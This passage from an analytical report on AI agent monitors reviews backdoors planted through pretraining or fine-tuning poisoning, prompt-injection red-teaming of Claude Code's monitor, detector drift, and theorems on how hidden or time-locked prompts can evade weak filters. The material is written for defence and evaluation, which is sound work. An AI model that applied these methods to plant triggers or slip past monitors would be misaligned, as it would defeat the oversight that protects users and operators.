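where ε is the share of the training text that is poisoned, and C and a are fitted to the results. Here the share matters. In a simple, smooth model of training, a would equal 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with the size of the model and the length of its training. An attacker who wants to spoil a model for everyone therefore needs more poison as the training set grows, but one who wants a hidden exception may not.

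### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not apply post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant or agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) included these stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor survived, and a trigger could make the agents run a command of the attacker's choice.

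The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare one that the attacker would have to plant. Larger models were more vulnerable. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0005 per cent of the text, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts.

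Later training sometimes weakens or deactivates a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Clean preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer, then deactivated it. But the same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three of four kinds of pretraining backdoor survived post-training. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on the behaviour it produces and when the model learned it, so developers can't count on later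 training to remove an undetected backdoor.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It also thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set, not producing enough of it. Hu and colleagues are less optimistic about inspection. Their poisoned documents read like ordinary prose, and so few are needed that a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Getting text in is also easier when a monitor learns from its own traffic, since anyone who can email the bookkeeper can supply content.

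### Routes into an agent monitor

The closest published test concerns models that sort security alerts. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on invented alerts, each with a user's name and a suspicious process. The training data combined 1,000 correctly labelled alerts with about 100 malicious alerts from one user, "Alice", that were falsely labelled benign. Both poisoned models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test.

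The models still scored 82.7 per cent overall, compared with 18 per cent or less before any fine-tuning, so a security team might have thought they had improved. But a model that dismissed every alert would have scored about the same, because 85 per cent of the ordinary alerts were benign. The experiment therefore does not show that the blind spot was limited to Alice. Qwen also missed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts after clean fine-tuning, although Llama missed only 20 per cent. The result shows that false labels can ruin a language-model detector, but it is weaker evidence that they can create a precise, hidden backdoor.

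Most of the argument about monitors that check agents relies on analogy. The table separates what researchers have demonstrated or observed from the step that is still only argued. Red-team collections are sets of attacks written by people a developer asks to break its system.

| Route | Demonstrated or observed | Still only an argument | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on flagged traffic | Laboratory attacks on spam, malware and alert classifiers | The same attack on an agent monitor | Experts check the labels | Expert time, and slower updates |
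| Red-team collections | Laboratory attacks through fine-tuning and preference data | An outsider joining as a contributor | Records of who supplied each example | Record-keeping, and the loss of good examples from a suspect source |
| User overrides | Organised false reports to Gmail | The same campaign against a monitor | Limits on each user's influence | Less weight for honest people who report often |
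| Stored memory | Laboratory attacks on agents' memory | The same attack on a monitor's memory | Restoring an earlier copy | Loss of useful notes made since |
| The underlying model | Pretraining backdoors in small agents | A backdoor in a monitor's verdicts | Trusted sources of training text | Less text, and less variety |

Souly and colleagues mention that attackers might reach fine-tuning data through outside contractors, but note that few researchers have studied how practical this is. Unlike the other routes, an attack through a monitor's memory needs no retraining. If a monitor keeps notes between sessions, a false note about a supplier could affect its next verdict, though deleting the note would end the attack.

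Bursztein reports that limits on accounts and network addresses have created a black market in both, so influence limits make an attack more expensive but do not rule it out. A strict limit could also prevent the monitor from learning a small firm's habits, because one bookkeeper may supply all the overrides.

A fixed test set can catch broad damage like the kind Nelson and colleagues caused, and it takes little work to run once experts have assembled it. It is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because the test would have to include the trigger. Severi and colleagues' poisoned classifier and Hu and colleagues' agents would both have passed an ordinary test. For agents, Hu and colleagues prefer to check each action before it runs, since a hidden trigger still has to produce a visible command. That protection is weaker if the checking model was trained on the same poisoned text.

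Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the monitor, is the quickest remedy once someone discovers poisoned data. The operator needs to know when the poisoned data arrived, which provenance records help establish, and needs a saved version from before that date. Rollback also discards everything the monitor has learned since that version, including how to recognise the newest frauds.

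## How quickly learned detectors go out of date

A monitor can fall behind the newest frauds even if nobody poisons it, because the emails and payments it checks keep changing after its training ends. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of data, compared with the data a model learned from. For example, suppliers may switch to new accounting software that makes their bills look different.

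*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) follows Gama and colleagues in defining drift more narrowly, as a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer. For example, emails announcing new bank details might nearly always be fraudulent until a large bank closes and thousands of honest suppliers have to move their accounts. The emails would read the same as before, but most would now be genuine.

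### Ordinary change and change caused by the detector

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) name several causes of drift in Android apps. Developers change how they write apps, Android itself changes, and malware authors adapt. The researchers consider the malware authors' adaptation the most important cause. Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out that attackers modify malware to add functions as well as to evade detectors.

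An effective detector causes some of the drift itself. If a monitor learns to block fake bills that misspell a supplier's name, thieves stop misspelling it, and a larger share of the remaining fraud is the kind the monitor misses. Its miss rate rises even if the suppliers and the number of thieves stay the same. Hotmail's filters had this effect on spammers, who gave up one way of disguising letters within about a year.

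Ordinary drift happens whether or not there is a detector, and harms it only by accident. An attacker looks for the detector's weak points, so *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) describes deliberate attacks as a worst case of concept drift. Studies of old malware can't easily separate the two, because a sample shows how a program changed but seldom why. They still need different remedies. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that updating malware detectors for ordinary drift did little to protect them from deliberate evasion, and that training them against evasion did little to protect them from drift.

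### Why mixing old and new samples inflates test scores

Researchers often test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle the samples, divide them into, say, ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until every part has been used for testing. If the samples span three years, the detector trains partly on malware newer than the malware in the test.

Shuffling the samples before splitting them into training and test sets makes the test much easier for a detector, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a thief sends 50 versions of one fake bill. Shuffling puts about 45 in the training set and 5 in the test set, so the monitor only has to recognise near copies of bills it was trained on. In real use, the first version would arrive before the monitor had been trained on any of them.

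Samples from the same source can inflate scores in the same way. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections of malicious prompts and harmless text, then trained classifiers on language models' internal activity as they read the samples. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text. On a shuffled mix of the collections, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996. When Fomin tested on each collection after leaving it out of training, the score fell to 0.912. Some collections contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so the classifier could do well on the mix by recognising a sample's source.

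*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, keeps every reworded version of an attack on the same side of the train/test split, which removes one source of inflated scores.

### The TESSERACT test

Pendlebury and colleagues measured the inflation on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware. They set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
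- The harmless and malicious samples in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can tell them apart by features that only newer apps have.
- The test must contain about the same share of malware as users really encounter, which the researchers put at 10 per cent for Android.

They reported results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine recall with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware:

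F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows the scores of two published classifiers. Drebin uses features that a program can read from an app without running it, such as the permissions the app requests. MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another.

| How the researchers tested | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All three years shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
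| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same dates, but 90% malware in training and test | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the realistic test, Drebin missed an average of 52 per cent of the malware each month and MaMaDroid missed 80 per cent. The last row shows that correct dates alone don't make a test realistic. When nine in ten apps are malware, there are few harmless ones to flag by mistake, so precision looks excellent.

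Even the realistic scores may be too high, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps whose correct label was uncertain. These were the apps that only one to three antivirus scanners had flagged, about 13 per cent of the archive they drew on.

### Area under time

A single score for the whole period hides how fast a detector declines, and a score for each month makes detectors hard to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed the area under time (AUT), which averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results:

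AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] ÷ 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in test period k, and N is the number of periods. A detector that scored 1 in every period would have an AUT of 1. The monthly F1 scores below are invented.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Averages of neighbours | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 | 0.65 |
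| Monitor B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.775, 0.725, 0.675 | 0.725 |

Monitor A would score higher than B in a test in the first month, but B is the better choice for a firm that can't update its monitor for four months. Pendlebury and colleagues found a real case. A deep-learning classifier had an AUT of 0.64 over 24 months, compared with 0.58 for Drebin, although Drebin did better in the first few months. The two had looked about equally good on shuffled data.

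AUT can still mislead a buyer. A monitor that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT as Monitor A, but A is getting worse and will probably do badly in month 5.

### Malware results from 2025 and 2026

Haque and colleagues collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the detector that did best on apps from the training years.

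| Apps in the test | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Some later years contain less malware, which alone lowers F1, so the miss rate is the better measure. The detector also flagged fewer harmless apps as it aged, so an owner who judged it by users' complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

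More evidence about each app does not stop the decline. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, records the contents, behaviour and internal structure of 858,859 apps. A detector that used only the contents fell from an F1 of 0.92 on apps from its training period to 0.40 on later apps and 0.36 on the latest. Adding other evidence made no real difference on the later apps but raised the score on the latest to 0.48. That score slightly overstates the method's performance, because the researchers reported the best combination of evidence for each period.

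Language models may go out of date more slowly than conventional detectors. In *Moirae* (2026), a conventional detector's accuracy fell from 92.5 per cent on apps from 2017 to 61.5 per cent on apps from 2021, while a language-model system with no special training stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent. The language-model system still missed about 23 per cent of the malware from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the two kinds of detector. Both comparisons probably break the rule about dates, because recent language models have learned from text written after 2021, which may include reports on the same malware.

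### What retraining costs and how well it works

Pendlebury and colleagues tested several ways of updating their classifiers each month. In the ones that took less work, experts labeled only the apps the classifier was least certain about.

| Apps labelled each month | Total over two years | Drebin's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The least certain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
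| The least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

A small amount of labelling brought much of the benefit. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so 709 apps would take about nine working days and all 71,988 about 900. But this method would miss an attack that the classifier classifies as harmless with high confidence, which is what an attacker aims for. Even full retraining left MaMaDroid at 0.68. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, again found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

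Another option is to retrain only when the data change. Berruz Chungata and colleagues trained a model to recognise typical samples, then tracked the ratio of unusual to typical samples in each new batch. A change in the ratio triggered retraining. In tests with four kinds of classifier, this method was nearly as accurate as retraining at regular intervals and required fewer new models. It also needs no labels to detect drift. Its weakness against thieves is that a fraud made to look like a typical bill would barely change the ratio.

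Language-model detectors need updates too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. A detector was trained on one month of data from 2023, and its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months without updates. Retraining the detector every week on labels it had produced itself cut its overall miss rate from about 4 to 0.3 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Retraining it on correct labels from people did no better.

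Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector still labelled most of the next week's prompts correctly, so it could be retrained on its own labels. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated attack that it had never seen, it caught only 10 and 14 per cent of those that produced harmful answers. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who did adapt could poison the detector by sending prompts that it would mislabel and then be trained on.

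### An update to Claude Code's monitor

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an update to a monitor in commercial use. In auto mode, the monitor allows or blocks the programming agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks, including data theft, into records of real coding sessions.

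Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and advice on how to stop them. Anthropic then changed the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

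Suppose the old monitor missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. The new one would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of about 78 misses. The net gain is large, but a defender has to repeat old tests after every update because an update can introduce new failures, like these 18. Across both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

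The result is good evidence that the changes did more than block the specific attacks Apollo had shared. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because Apollo supplied both sets of attacks, which may have been similar, and a fixed set can't show what someone who studied the new monitor would achieve. The exercise also mainly tested whether the monitor recognised harmful actions, not whether it resisted text written to mislead it. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the new version blocks by mistake.

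### When more training attacks don't help

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks can be worse for training than a smaller one. The researchers used automated tools to generate prompt injections against agents built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, then trained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. They tested each copy on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that it had not seen in training. The last column shows the highest of the three success rates.

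| Attack tool | Practice tasks hijacked | Attacks collected | Highest hijack rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| The researchers' own tool | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% |

PISmith collected far more attacks than RL-Hammer, but the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers think this is partly because both tools earned a reward whenever an attack worked, so they kept rewording a few successful tricks. Both had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in the text, so a tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. The agent may therefore have seen thousands of near-duplicates and learned to resist only a few tricks.

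The researchers gave their own tool an extra reward for successful attacks that used a new trick. It produced the largest collection of attacks and the most resistant agent, so a large collection did no harm when the attacks were varied.

The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. They repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but the difference was only one or two tasks in every setting except the one in the table.

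He and colleagues trained agents rather than monitors, but near-duplicates could mislead monitor developers in the same way. Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 web injections, but most came from a few dozen templates, so a monitor trained on all of them would see much less variety than 9,676 distinct injections would provide. Anthropic's update partly avoided this problem because it mainly gave the monitor information it had lacked instead of more examples.

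### How fast defenders can update

Piet and colleagues argue that a separate detector is easier to keep up to date than a leading language model. Retraining the model is so expensive that its safety training may be months behind the latest attacks, but they could retrain their small detector every week.

Finding out that the monitor was wrong can take longer than retraining it. Pendlebury and colleagues used apps that were already a few years old partly because antivirus scanners' verdicts take about a year to settle. Suppose a fraud is discovered when a supplier complains about an unpaid bill after 30 days, and the monitor's maker retrains it every week. The next update will come three and a half days later on average, so similar fraudulent bills can get through for more than a month. An attacker can work much faster. He and colleagues tested their agents with automated searches that made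 up to about 250 attempts on each task, revising the attack after each failure.

Published test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's post of August 7, 2026, compared auto mode with the equivalent feature in OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on July 17. OpenAI had released a new version by the time the post appeared, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new version could change the results.

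### When the underlying model is replaced

Developers also replace the language model a monitor runs on, and what they know about the old model may not apply to the new one. Fomin's classifiers read a model's internal activity, which differs between models, so each new model needs a newly trained classifier. Shuffled tests also overstated performance by different amounts across four models, from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

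Retraining detectors on their own verdicts can help one and harm another. When Piet and colleagues did this weekly, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 98.0 to 99.8 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. When they froze a model of the same size and trained only a small classifier on top of it, the share fell from 96.4 to 95.6 per cent. Both versions caught more than 99 per cent when retrained on correct labels, so the update method has to suit the detector's design.

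Replacing the agent's model can cause drift without any attacker, because the new agent may use different commands or explain itself differently. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) notes that companies release monitors and models on separate schedules. Apollo expects to repeat its tests when a monitor is updated or when the models it watches become riskier. Until someone repeats the tests, a miss rate measured with the old agent and monitor is only a rough guide to the miss rate of the new pair.

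## What the mathematical limits on filtering prove

A monitor may still have weaknesses however often developers retest and update it. Three mathematical results bear on whether any filter could be free of them. One is Fred Cohen's theorem about computer viruses, from the 1980s. The other two, from 2025, concern filters for language models. Their proofs don't show that attackers can always get past such filters, although popular accounts of both conclude this. The proofs also don't cover some kinds of agent monitor.

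### Cohen's theorem about viruses

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a version of itself. He proved that no detector can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Cohen published a journal version, *Computer Viruses*, in 1987.

To prove this, suppose a perfect detector exists. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

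| Detector's verdict on the program | What the program then does | What the program really is |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Infects nothing | Not a virus |
| Not a virus | Infects other programs | A virus |

The detector is wrong either way, so no detector can be perfect. The argument holds however the detector works, including when it is built on a language model.

Cohen pointed out that for any virus detector, someone can write a virus that evades it. A different detector may catch that virus easily, and Cohen noted that someone can always write one that does. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) presents Cohen's theorem alongside a later one that goes further. The later theorem shows that some viruses change as they spread in such a way that no single detector can recognise every version without making errors.

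As a practical measure, Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and misses in order to catch most viruses, for example by reporting events that are rare in normal use. He also warned that an attacker who knew the reporting threshold could stay below it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends this kind of result to the output of language models. A rule is decidable if some program can always work out whether a text breaks it. If a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, so a filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones. Letting the filter make random choices doesn't help, because it will still be wrong at least half the time on some text.

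The theorem may not apply when programs have a time limit. If the operator stops every program after 60 seconds, a detector could in principle run each program for 60 seconds on an exact copy of the computer and see what the program does.

Amer and colleagues study a similar question, whether a stranger's email will make an agent do something harmful. They prove that no program can always answer it if the recipient carries out every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They stress that real agents and people are not like this, so the result does not show how easily a stranger can persuade them or inject instructions into them.

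### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) set out to prove that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include filters, monitors and any other checks on what an AI system accepts or does. Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and published the final version in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

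The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1974, Gregory Chaitin gave a version about the lengths of computer programs, and Vassilev applies that version to prompts.

Vassilev starts with a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable, and a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof. The checker accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The theorem is that, for every checker, some true statement about the unacceptable prompts has no proof that the checker will accept. The statement in question has the form "every program that outputs prompt x is more than n bits long". The argument has four steps:

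1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless text to one makes a longer one. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a search program that tries every unacceptable prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts, and outputs that prompt.
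3. The search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
4. A program of 10,020 bits has now output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, needs a program of more than 1,000,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

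Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the proof shows that the checker cannot verify a statement about how long a program must be to output the prompt. A filter only has to determine whether the prompt is unacceptable, and the proof does not show that every filter must sometimes get this wrong.

Suppose a policy bans every message that contains the word "plumber". A very simple program can enforce it without error, even though there are infinitely many banned messages and Chaitin's unprovable statements exist for them too. There seems to be no published criticism of Vassilev's proof, but Amer and colleagues' theorem supports this objection because it allows a perfect filter for any decidable rule. Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of policies that depend on what a message means or causes, but it would need a different proof.

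Real systems limit the length of a prompt, and Vassilev offers a second theorem for them. With a length limit, however, there are only finitely many possible prompts, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones would be a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues make the same point about outputs of limited length. Nobody could compile such a list in practice because, as Vassilev notes, there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits in a modern model's input. This practical limit is a good reason to expect missed attacks, but it does not make a perfect filter logically impossible.

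When NIST announced the paper in June 2026, it said the proof implies that some prompt can get an AI system to break its rules, whatever they are. It recommended that organisations keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend.

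This advice is sensible even if the theorem proves less than NIST suggests. The update to Claude Code's monitor caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, which is some evidence that the first two steps work. The cost goal is harder to reach against a thief, because one successful invoice can pay for many failed attempts.

### Ball and colleagues on filters that are weaker than the model

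*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have much less computing time than the model they protect. Operators often choose small filters because large ones add delay and expense. In the paper's set-up, the filter's developer can train it on data and test prompts on the model, but the filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings when in use. It must also accept nearly all ordinary prompts, so it cannot succeed by blocking everything.

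The main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have proposed several kinds. The best known asks for

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The solver starts with r, squares it and keeps the remainder, then repeats this until there have been t squarings. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors are no help. The puzzle's maker chose n by multiplying two prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

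For example, suppose r is 2, n is 77 and t is 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results to get 60. 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the primes.

For any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there provably exist a model and a source of hostile prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these hostile prompts from ordinary ones. In the proof, each hostile prompt reads like an ordinary one, but its apparently random word choices encode a locked instruction, which the model has enough time to unlock but the filter doesn't.

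Xu's limit on monitors applies when harmful and harmless transcripts really are alike. In Ball and colleagues' construction, hostile prompts differ from ordinary ones, but a fast filter cannot detect the difference, so it does hardly better than guessing. If it blocks 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, it will block only about 1 per cent of hostile ones.

If the model can take t steps in sequence, a filter counts as "much faster" when it is limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took 1,000,000 steps, the theorem would apply to filters limited to fewer than about 1,000. The theorem may therefore not cover a monitor with half or a tenth of the agent's computing time, though that does not make such a monitor safe.

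The more important limit is that the model in the proof is built to solve the puzzles. The theorem shows that someone could replace an honest model with a malicious one that a weak filter could not make safe. It does not show that any given model in use is already open to the puzzle-based attack, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT class taught by Greg Gluch, one of the researchers. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) leaves out this qualification and presents the result as covering every filter-based system and all future technologies.

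Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived, but argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, adds that an outsider who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This argument is fair for a regulator checking a model it doesn't trust, but it matters less to an operator mainly worried about a stranger's email to an honestly trained agent.

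The 2025 paper also covers models that cooperate with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model publishes a key that the attacker uses, no filter with a practical running time can detect the hostile prompts, even a filter more powerful than the model. A backdoor from poisoned training data is a cruder version of this arrangement, in which the agent responds to a trigger that the monitor may not recognise.

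Filtering a model's outputs can be just as hard. Ball and colleagues prove that a model's harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from its safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that the harm is very hard to work out from the output, and they accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them also face limits, under further assumptions. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related result about defences that rewrite a model's input.

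The researchers conclude in the 2026 version that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. The theorem is a reason not to rely on a very small filter, but it does not show that a larger one would be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that even a filter as powerful as the model might be vulnerable to inputs designed to fool it.

### From existence to risk

None of the three results measures how hard it is to find an input that defeats a real monitor, how often such an input would work or how much harm it would do. Vassilev says explicitly that the proof gives attackers no recipe. Amer and colleagues show how these quantities combine. If a share α of uses come from an attacker, each such use succeeds with probability σ, and a success costs at least λ, then

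expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 comes from a thief, the monitor misses 5 per cent of the thief's invoices, and each miss costs $10,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per invoice. Either cutting the miss rate to 0.5 per cent or capping each payment at $1,000 would reduce that to 5 cents without making the monitor perfect. The figure for the cap assumes that the thief sends no more invoices than before.

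Antivirus software shows the same gap between proof and practice. Before most people had heard of computer viruses, Cohen had proved that no scanner could be perfect. Scanners were still worth running because they stopped much of the common malware, and people who wrote new malware had to work to evade them.

A trustworthy monitor here needs error rates that hold under attack, but they need not be zero. Cohen's theorem rules out a detector that is never wrong about any program, but not one that misses a steady 5 per cent of the viruses people actually write. Ball and colleagues' result is more troubling because, in the case they construct, an attacker can push the miss rate close to 100 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out whether an attacker can do anything similar with an ordinary agent.

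### Monitors that may refuse, or that see only actions

The theorems apply differently to monitors that are free to block anything they can't interpret, and to monitors that judge only the agent's actions.

| Result | Monitor that blocks whatever it cannot interpret | Monitor that sees only actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Not ruled out, if it may block harmless programs | Not ruled out for a fixed list of forbidden actions |
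| Vassilev | A statement it cannot verify can lead to a block instead of a miss | Vassilev includes such monitors, but the proof does not show that they miss anything |
| Ball and colleagues | Ruled out in the constructed case, because the hostile prompts look ordinary | Ruled out only where the harm is too hard to work out from the action |

A filter that blocks by default can wrongly block infinitely many texts and still interfere little with ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and almost none of the permitted text that people actually send. It passes the permitted texts from a large but finite set of common ones and blocks everything else. Building this filter requires working out which texts in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no general method can do this for every set.

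Gluch's lecture describes another approach, which Goldwasser and others proposed in 2020. The defender declines to give a verdict if any two rules that fit all the past examples disagree about the new one. If all the rules that fit agree, and the correct rule is among them, the verdict must be right, whoever wrote the input. Under certain conditions, the defence also rarely declines on ordinary inputs. For invoices, the correct rule may be missing from those the defender considered, because nobody has a complete set of candidate rules for recognising fraud.

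An attacker can also use refusals against the operator, as Zanolini did by making an invoice email look tampered with. Amer and colleagues argue more generally that designers should not treat blocking as a harmless error, because the blocked material may include something people need, such as a warning.

Monitors that see only actions can sometimes enforce a rule perfectly. Amer and colleagues prove this for a monitor that has a fixed list of forbidden actions, sees every action the agent attempts and can stop each one in time. Such a monitor can wait until the agent attempts something on the list, so it doesn't have to predict what a program or an email will lead to.

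The guarantee no longer holds when the harm lies in the content of an action. Writing a file is normally harmless, but the file may contain a program that does damage when another computer runs it. To stop the agent from delivering such a program, the monitor has to judge the program itself, which is Cohen's problem again. Cohen described a similar difficulty in 1984 using a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's text into a working program. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is doing its normal job but counts as a virus under Cohen's definition, so watching what a program does is not enough to tell legitimate use from an attack.

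A program can easily and exactly enforce a rule that the bookkeeper pay only accounts in the vendor record, by looking up each account number. This is consistent with all three theorems. But the rule would block the first payment to an honest new plumber and allow a payment to an account that a thief had added to the record.

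## Monitors that are not shown untrusted content

A program that looks up account numbers in the vendor record doesn't need to read the stranger's email. Similarly, some monitors built on language models compare the agent's proposed action with the user's request without seeing the email, web page or file that may have prompted the action. If the bookkeeper asked for a summary of an email and the agent tries to delete the mailbox, such a monitor can block the deletion whatever the email contains. Because the monitor never reads the email, the stranger cannot instruct it directly, but it also lacks evidence that might show whether a payment is fraudulent.

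### Willison's two models

The idea began as a way to build agents. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and Willison assumes an attacker could take control of it at any moment. A controller, an ordinary program, passes work between them and stores text under variable names.

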